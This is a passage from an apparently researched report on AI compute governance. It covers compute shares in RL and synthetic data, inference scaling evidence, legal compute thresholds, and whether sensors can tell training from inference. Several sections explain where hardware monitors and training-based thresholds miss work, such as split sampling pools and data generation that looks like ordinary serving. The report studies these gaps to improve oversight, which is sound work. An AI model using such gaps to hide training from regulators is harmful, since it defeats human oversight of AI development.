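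Measurements of time support the same conclusion, though they vary widely. He and colleagues found that sampling took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a maths model when responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. Zhao and colleagues measured 64% to 82%. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, measured 66% and 72% in two experiments, and speculative decoding reduced these shares to 53% and 63%. Gao and colleagues found 54% on software tasks, where setting up the test environments took another 15%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports the lowest share, 49%, which rose to 58% with long reasoning. These shares include time when chips were idle until the last rollout in a batch finished.

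The best division of chips between sampling and updates depends on how fast each side works, since the slower side limits the whole loop. Iso and colleagues gave sampling 12 of 16 nodes in one test, while *Qwen-CUA* describes an even split of 64. In *AREAL-DTA* (2026), an existing system worked best with 2 of 8 GPUs on sampling. A new method sped up the updates by avoiding repeated work on text shared by several rollouts, which raised the best number to 5. A monitor who found a group of chips doing updates could not use a standard ratio to calculate how many others were sampling.

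Beam's RL may have used more chip time than its pre-training but fewer operations. Pre-training used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The RL pools would have used 2.2 times as much chip time as pre-training if they ran at full size for four weeks. If the trainers ran at 7.7% to 13.7% utilisation, the updates and sampling together took 1.1 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly a third to just over half of the pre-training total.

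Developers' own records can also leave out sampling. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), verl, a leading software framework for RL, reports a utilisation figure that covers only the weight updates. A developer who calculated total training compute from that figure would miss all the compute used for sampling.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Inference can also produce text that developers later use to train a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains how this could work. A model with plenty of time to reason writes many proofs or programs, a checker picks out the good ones, and the developer adds them to the pre-training data for the next model. There is no such checker for essays, but a model could edit its drafts several times and keep only the best.

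Reflection AI did something similar for part of Beam's training data. It turned questions from online forums into standalone problems, had a model answer each one without seeing the accepted solution, and then removed the incorrect answers.

When one model writes training data for another, inference's share of the compute depends on how much text the developer discards and how large the writer is relative to the learner. If the models are the same size, writing takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated, and training takes 6 for each token kept. Writing is then a quarter of the total if the developer keeps everything, and 77% if the developer keeps one token in ten (20 FLOP of writing for every 6 of training). It is also 77% if the developer keeps everything but the writer is ten times larger than the learner.

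Generating synthetic training data needs far less coordination than RL. The weights of the model that writes the data stay fixed, so the training chips don't have to send back updates, and the developer can produce the data months in advance. Only text has to move between sites. A trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 4 TB, which fits on a single disk. Even a Taalas chip could contribute if the model built into it was good enough.

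Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student trains on text generated by the teacher, which takes the same computation as other training on synthetic data. Reflection AI used a more elaborate version to combine two variants of Beam, one trained for agentic tasks and the other for conversation and safety. The student generated rollouts, and one of the two variants, acting as the teacher, processed each rollout. At every position, the trainers compared the probabilities that the student and teacher gave to each possible next token, and adjusted the student solely to bring them closer.

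If the student and teacher are the same size, this takes 2 FLOP per parameter for the student to generate the rollout, 2 for the teacher to process it and 6 for the update, so inference makes up 40% of the operations. The teacher processes the tokens of each rollout in parallel, as in prefill, so a chip specialised for decode would have little advantage in that step.

### Repeated amplification and distillation

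Ord also considers what would happen if developers repeated the process. They would amplify a model by giving it much more inference, distil the better results into a new model that needs less inference, and then amplify the new model.

DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Its neural network estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move in a given position, and who would win. On its own, the network chose moves without looking ahead. To amplify it, DeepMind added a search that explored possible moves and replies, calling the network thousands of times. This stronger player then played 25,000 games against itself. In the distillation step, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winners of the games. DeepMind then repeated the cycle with the improved network, which made the next search stronger.

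After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. With search, its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional, so much of what the search had found was now in the weights.

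Almost all the computation in such a system is inference. If the search calls the network 1,000 times for each move, and training uses each position once, inference takes 2,000 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, or 99.7% of the total.

For a language model, amplification would mean letting it reason at length, and distillation would mean training a new model to give the same final answers without the reasoning. Ord is unsure whether this would work. Progress might stop early, each round might need a larger model or take too long, and the practical problems might take years of engineering to solve. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules always determine who won. Mathematics and programming come close to this, but most other work does not.

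Part of the cycle is already normal practice. Before Beam's main RL run, Reflection AI briefly trained the model on rollouts from an earlier version of itself, filtered for correctness. One short round like this is not evidence that dozens of rounds would keep producing better models.

### What would a monitor still see?

All these methods eventually change a model's weights, so a developer needs hardware that can train. Some other training methods use only forward passes, trying small random changes to the weights and moving towards those that give better results. A monitor who found only Beam's trainers would correctly conclude that someone was training a model, but would underestimate the size of the RL run by a factor of five or six, because the trainers were less than a fifth of its chips. With a system like AlphaGo Zero, the error could be far larger.

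This problem arises only when developers separate the two pools. Zhao and colleagues note that mainstream RL frameworks tend to run sampling and updates on the same servers, which alternate between them. An inspector at such a site would find all the chips in one place, although each would be running inference much of the time.

RL also needs a capable model to start from, and pre-training one is still a large and conspicuous job. Pre-training Beam took 6,144 GPUs, more than three times the number used as RL trainers. But Beam's weights are open for anyone to download, so another developer could start from them and skip pre-training.

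Chips that generate samples for an RL run may receive a full set of new weights every few minutes, whereas a commercial inference service can use the same weights for weeks. This difference could be visible to a monitor. Chips that generate synthetic data receive no such updates, and their work can be identical to serving customers.

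## Does inference compute raise capability after training?

An operator with more inference chips can use them in two ways without changing a model's weights. The first, called inference scaling, is to use more computation on each task by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts, which often produces better answers. The second is to run more copies of the model at once, which produces more work of the same quality. The same chips can do both, so the operator can choose between quality and quantity at any time.

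### Ord's rule of thumb

In February 2025, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* proposed a rule for comparing inference with pre-training. It counts both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that then gets 10,000 times more inference compute. Those four orders of magnitude are equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (which Ord rounds to 10^27), even though its training total is still 10^24 FLOP.

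For a small number of tasks, using more inference takes far less computation than training a larger model. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and normally writes 500 tokens per answer. With 10,000 times more inference, it writes 5 million tokens per task, which takes about 10^18 FLOP if we ignore the extra computation that long texts require. A thousand such tasks would take a thousandth of the computation used to train the model. The operator could do about 600 million of them before using as much computation as training the larger model would take. Ord expected the threat to appear first when someone applies an enormous amount of inference to a few important tasks.

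### Where the 0.7 comes from

The coefficient lies within a range that Ord took from two earlier studies, in which one order of magnitude more inference often helped as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pre-training. The first was Jones's 2021 work on programs that play the board game Hex. In the second, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex experiments and added several techniques for language and vision models. Both studies predate OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in late 2024.

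Villalobos and Atkinson expected the exchange rate to depend on the task:

| Type of task | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Training saved (orders of magnitude) | Implied coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 | about 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2–3 | about 2 | 0.7–1 |
| Code and formal proofs that are cheap to check | 5–6 | 3–4 | 0.5–0.8 |

A coefficient of 0.7 is reasonable for all three types, but the range over which the rule holds is a bigger problem. Ord's example replaces 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, while most language tasks in the table allow only about one. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could save two to three. Larger savings required tasks such as writing a program to pass automatic tests, where an operator can generate huge numbers of attempts and keep one that works.

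The October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) replaced the formula with the claim that ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. It added that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, but kept the example.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the exchange rate between training and inference compute on newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, leading models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which implies a coefficient of 0.71, almost exactly Ord's. But 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the coefficient should be closer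 to 0.9. It would probably be higher still if inference were measured in FLOP instead of tokens, since models with less training tend to be smaller and use fewer FLOP per token.

This result covers only one order of magnitude of training and compares different models rather than one model at different budgets, so it gives little support to an example that spans almost three orders of magnitude. In the same data, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every inference budget.

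Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law to more than 100 models and looks for the best use of a compute budget that covers both training and repeated sampling. The best choice is consistently a small model trained on far more text than usual, because each sample from it takes less compute.

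### Measured gains at fixed weights

Tests that give the same model larger and larger budgets provide cleaner evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has done the most extensive ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct.

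The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level evaluators typically use. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase, since the budgets grew by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
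| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small mostly because its typical budget is already close to the limit. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times more tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

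Inference compute has a larger effect on cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so almost anyone could afford a budget of this size.

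AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14.

Part of this gain arises because longer tasks take more tokens. In AISI's data, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. A low token limit stops an agent before it can finish a long task, even if it is working well. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. In METR's data on software tasks, Redwood Research found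 that this relative cost had not risen across successive frontier models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Most of the recent growth in time horizons therefore came from better models rather than higher spending relative to human cost.

### Which tasks benefit, and where gains stop

Extra inference helps most when the model can check whether its answer is right. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the model received feedback and by 9 when it did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the practical benefit, because the scoring counts any correct submission, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. A user without an answer key would have to choose between the submissions.

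The same limit applies to repeated sampling. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, cites 2024 work by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of samples increased across four orders of magnitude. Where no automatic check was available, common methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred samples. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, finding that extra inference beats extra training only when the model that scores the answers is good and the task is easy enough.

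Newer models also make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. METR (2026) found a similar split when it had agents attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR reran their final programs, the gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but human experts would have achieved more for the same money once spending passed a certain level, which was at most about $3,000. Running experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most attempts, so METR's results are only indirect evidence about inference.

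Some tasks now justify very large inference budgets. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. One attempt lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 56%.

### Does inference only draw out what training put in?

A sceptic could argue that inference only draws out abilities that training put into the weights. If so, training would still limit what a model can do, and a monitor who tracked training would know roughly what that limit was.

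There is good evidence that inference compute can raise capability only up to a ceiling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, observes that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, which suggests that extra spending soon stops helping. Ord sees the same pattern in METR's cost data for GPT-5 and other agents. Each agent's time horizon eventually stops growing as its budget increases, while people can keep completing longer tasks when paid for more hours.

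But a model can also produce results that were not in its training data. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The model presumably learned those ideas in training, but it could not have learned the proof there, because no proof existed. OpenAI then measured how the success rate on this problem changed with the amount of inference.

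AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer case, since search improved its play from professional level to far beyond any human player using the same final weights. Agents can also learn things during a task that were not in their training data, for example by running a program and reading the error message.

Each model probably has a ceiling for a given way of using inference, but that ceiling can be far above the model's performance at ordinary budgets, and evaluators often don't reach it. All ten models that AISI tested on a set of short cyber tasks were still improving at the largest budget tested. In another AISI test, a simulated attack on a company network, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A later version levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps, so the test may have been too easy to show its limit. Better methods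 of using inference can also raise the ceiling without further training. A monitor who knows only how much compute was used to train a model therefore cannot tell how capable it would be with a large inference budget.

### More copies or better answers

A larger fleet of chips can also run more agents. Their number follows from a simple division:

Number of agents = total tokens per day ÷ tokens per agent per day

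In October 2025 Epoch AI used this method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It put the output of OpenAI's inference chips at about 19 trillion tokens a day. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the chips could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. If each worker needed only about 240,000 tokens a day, the equivalent of a person's verbal thinking in a working day, the chips could run 80 million. Epoch AI's central estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could replace people only on tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

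If each agent uses twice as many tokens to reason, the same fleet can run half as many agents. The table starts with a fleet that produces 10 trillion tokens a day and agents that each use 1 million, and applies Ord's rule to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| Inference per agent | Number of agents | Tokens per second for each | Equivalent training by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 million | 12 | 10^24 FLOP |
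| 10× | 1 million | 120 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100× | 100,000 | 1,200 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000× | 10,000 | 12,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000× | 1,000 | 120,000 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |

The evidence for the last column is weak below the third row, except on tasks that are easy to check. Every row has the same total number of tokens, so a monitor who measured only the fleet's output could not distinguish 10 million ordinary agents from 1,000 that reason at far greater length.

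Generation speed is another limit. In the table, a rack of Groq LPUs produced 3,400 tokens per second on a small model. At that speed, an agent in the last two rows could not generate all its tokens in a single sequence within a day, so the operator would have to wait longer or split the work into parallel attempts. Ord similarly notes that an operator can think of the same trade-off as running slower agents rather than fewer. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks such as software engineering, where each step builds on the last. Chips with very fast decode are therefore valuable because they let an agent do more sequential reasoning before a deadline.

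Agents that work with long texts also reduce the total number of tokens a fleet of chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates this effect for all the NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025, assuming they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the GPUs could produce 20 billion tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million. At 35 tokens per second for each agent, the number of agents that could run at once would fall from about 570 million to 14 million.

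Over time, a given level of quality requires less inference. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, though it expects the decline might slow because very small models may never be good agents. At that rate, a result that costs 100 times as much as an ordinary task would fall to that task's current cost in two to three years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year.

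## Do legal compute thresholds count inference?

Legal compute thresholds count some inference. In the EU and California, the compute total can include inference that a developer runs while making a model, such as generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. But none of the thresholds counts inference after a model's release or the number of copies running.

### The thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider has extra obligations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. Three states have since put the 10^26 threshold into their laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

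| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before release |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked | Training |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect since January 2026 | Training, fine-tuning and later modifications |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted December 2025 | Training |
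| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed July 2026 | Training |

California's law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), all such developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. A recent order by President Trump set up a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models without naming a compute threshold, leaving that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

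Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* quotes the state's definition, which covers "integer or floating-point operations". A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by training in an integer format. The definition doesn't weight operations by precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though a chip can do several 4-bit operations in the time of one 16-bit operation.

### Do rollouts and synthetic data count?

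Under the recital mentioned earlier, compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the EU threshold. The recital covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release. Reinforcement learning is such an activity and requires rollouts, so the natural reading includes them too. But a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't create obligations. Ansari lists the EU threshold as not addressing inference, which is true of inference after release but too broad for inference used to develop a model.

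California's total includes the computation for fine-tuning and later modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which cites the Wharton School. Reinforcement learning modifies a model after pre-training, so its weight updates count, and the rollouts those updates depend on probably do too. It is less clear whether generating synthetic data counts, because the definition does not mention it. A developer could argue that text written by another model months before a training run is an input to the run rather than part of it, like text bought from a publisher.

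Counting rollouts makes little difference to an ordinary training total. On the estimates given earlier, including them would raise Beam's total by only 7% to 10%, and it would stay below 10^25 operations either way. Sampling occupied most of the chips in Beam's main reinforcement-learning run but accounted for a minority of the operations. A law that counts operations gives little weight to this kind of work, which occupies chips for a long time while they wait for memory.

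The rule matters much more when a developer generates far more text than it uses. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP training a model entirely on synthetic text, generated by a model of the same size, and keeps one generated token in ten. Generating the text takes another 10^25 FLOP. If that compute counts, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Otherwise, the total is less than a third of the threshold. For a system like AlphaGo Zero, counting the search would multiply the total by more than 300.

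In these cases the law can cover work that a sensor would correctly label inference. A regulator then has to rely on the developer's records to learn that the output went into training. Records made for other purposes may leave out the compute used to generate that output, and a cloud company's bills don't show what a customer did elsewhere. Developers may not know the total compute if they downloaded or bought text written by someone else's model.

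*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's law relies on companies to disclose evidence about their risk management and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. The report treats the question of which companies the law should cover as unresolved. A large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of a training run near the threshold, which Heim and Koessler put at about $70 million in 2024.

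### Inference after release

Once training ends, running the model does not add to the compute counted toward a legal threshold. A company running a thousand agents has the same status under the threshold as one running ten million on the same model, even if the second gives each agent a hundred times more computation to reason with. Inference can take up a large share of a developer's compute. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute for inference.

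Some legal duties apply to a model in use, but only if it has crossed the training threshold. In California, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses risks before deploying a frontier model or using it "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties could reveal a large number of internal agents, but the law does not define extensive use by a number of tokens, operations or copies.

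A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. This requirement may well apply when the developer changes the weights, but it probably does not apply when the developer lets the model reason for longer without changing its weights. Longer reasoning could still improve the results more than a small change to the weights would.

Agents that do AI research are another gap in compute thresholds. If a thousand agents spend a month finding a more efficient training method, their work may improve the next model more than a larger training run would. But they are not training it in the ordinary sense, and their output may be only a few pages of code. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel of experts has recommended that California require developers to disclose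 how much computing they use to automate AI development. Developers would then have to report the amount of some of their inference. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency published the recommendation on November 16, but that the proposals need the legislature's approval.

### Three gaps in rules based on training

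*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, divides the problem into three gaps and proposes a reform for each. It finds the assumption that training determines capability in developers' own safety policies as well as in the law.

**Threshold decoupling** means that a developer can train a model below the threshold and then use enough inference to match models above it. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 is good evidence that a model below the threshold can be highly capable, but weaker evidence that inference was the reason, because efficient training and reinforcement learning also contributed. If the training figure is complete, R1 would have stayed below the threshold even with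 its reinforcement learning rollouts counted.

Ansari describes a larger effect, in which heavy inference cuts the training compute needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. By Ord's rule of thumb, this would take nearly three orders of magnitude more inference, which is plausible mainly for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

**Evaluation staleness** arises when evaluators test a model with one inference budget and users later run it with a larger one. The evidence for this gap is stronger, since many models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests were still improving at the largest budgets. The gap also affects models above the threshold. A developer can comply fully with the law, evaluate its model before release and still report a capability level that is soon out of date.

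**Reasoning opacity** concerns whether auditors can inspect how a model reached an answer. Many developers hide their models' reasoning, and even visible reasoning doesn't reliably reflect what produced the answer. This is a general problem for oversight, and counting inference more completely would not solve it.

All three gaps grow when a model works as an agent, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold. The model scores below the level that would count as dangerous when it is tested on its own with a standard budget. With tools and many attempts, the agent can search for weaknesses, try them out and look up newly published vulnerabilities.

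To address the first gap, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call. Two further reforms would have evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at that budget and developers log full reasoning traces for high-risk uses. All three could become technical annexes to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, without new legislation.

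Testing at a declared maximum would clearly improve on testing at an arbitrary low budget. But a limit on each call doesn't limit the total compute used on a task, since an agent can make another call when one ends, and an operator can run many calls in parallel and choose the best result. Evaluators would need a declared budget for the whole task, and even that wouldn't show how many tasks were running at once.

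The declarations also work only if a company controls the servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose a larger inference budget, so Caparelli Piochi suggests that the model's developer simply disclose the relevant information when releasing it. The reforms do not cover distillation, which can make a small model more capable without extra inference at run time.

### Claude models below 10^26

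The 10^26 threshold can also miss frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

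*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning. Leaving out everything after pre-training therefore doesn't explain the low total. The low total also isn't evidence that Anthropic replaced training with inference at run time, since better training methods alone could explain it.

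Under the three state laws, a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. When Anthropic releases such a model, it does not have to publish the report that California requires for new frontier models. The company's other duties depend on whether it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, which it probably has. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, Claude Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If so, the laws cover Anthropic as a company, but not the release of most of its models.

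The EU threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, is ten times lower and remains more effective. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be well above it, though Anthropic has not said how far below 10^26 FLOP its models were.

Outsiders are poor at estimating these totals. Nesov guessed that an earlier line of large Claude models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then lowered the estimate after Kaplan's post. A regulator that relied on public estimates to decide which developers to question could make similar errors.

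OpenAI also departed from the trend of ever larger training runs with GPT-5, which used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by Transformer. Continuing the trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's Josh You calculated that such a run would have needed at least 200,000, and probably more, of the roughly 500,000 GPUs OpenAI had at the start of 2025. The company also needed chips for users and experiments. Demand for inference can therefore keep a training run below a threshold by competing for the same chips.

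### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds see them as an easy-to-apply first filter, not an accurate measure of risk. Heim and Koessler expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics. Ansari, who is much more critical, agrees that thresholds are useful for initial screening.

It is worse for a filter to miss a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one. A closer look will clear the harmless model, but nobody may look at the dangerous one. The 10^26 threshold already performs badly because it misses some frontier models. A threshold of 10^25 would catch more of these, but DeepSeek-R1 would still have fallen below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute total is below the threshold. This is only a partial remedy, because something other than the total has to bring the model to the Commission's attention.

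Lowering the threshold means regulators must examine more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

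The two aims of updating therefore conflict. Regulators would raise the threshold as training runs grow, to keep the number of covered models manageable, but lower it as training becomes more efficient, to keep catching models with a given dangerous ability. Nesov guesses that methods developed in 2026 could cut the computation needed to match Claude Fable 5.0 by about two-thirds. If that is right, a threshold set just low enough to catch Claude Fable 5.0 would miss an equally capable model trained with the new methods.

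In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill has a 10^25 threshold, and Sacks argued that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue test like California's could exempt those companies from the heavier duties while keeping a low compute threshold, but it would also exempt a small company with an unusually capable model.

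Thresholds can also be slow to update. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, without rewriting the law. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust the scope of SB 53 by regulation, but removed that power before passing the bill. Instead, a state agency makes annual recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

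In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Pre-training loss accounts for even less inference than a FLOP total does, because it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

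The case for keeping a FLOP threshold is strongest for the most capable models. In the data that Ruiloba Portilla analysed, models with more training scored higher at every inference budget. A developer that combines the largest training run with heavy inference should therefore still have an advantage over one that relies on inference alone. A low enough threshold would probably flag the leading models, and evaluators could then test them with large inference budgets. It would be less reliable for finding models that catch up a year later with less training compute, and at any level it would not show regulators how many copies are running.

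## Can sensors tell training from inference?

In tests on NVIDIA GPUs, sensors distinguished training from inference with 97% to 98% accuracy. Regulators could use such sensors to check what developers report about their training runs. But the tests did not cover inference-only chips or reinforcement learning (RL) rollouts. A sensor that labels a rollout as inference is correct, even though the rollout helps train a model.

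### How training shows up in measurements

The parts of a training step load a chip differently. In the forward and backward passes, the arithmetic units are busy and the chip draws a lot of power. The power traces in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) show a short burst for the forward pass and a longer, more variable one for the backward pass. The optimiser then updates the weights, reading and rewriting several numbers for each one but doing little arithmetic. Memory bandwidth limits the update, so power briefly falls. This dip makes the update easy to recognise in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings.

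Inference has only forward passes. On a chip that serves users, power rises with each prefill and falls during decode, but under a steady load it does not drop to the idle level. By contrast, *LLM-PowerTrace* shows large, regular drops in power during fine-tuning, whenever the program pauses to save a copy of the weights.

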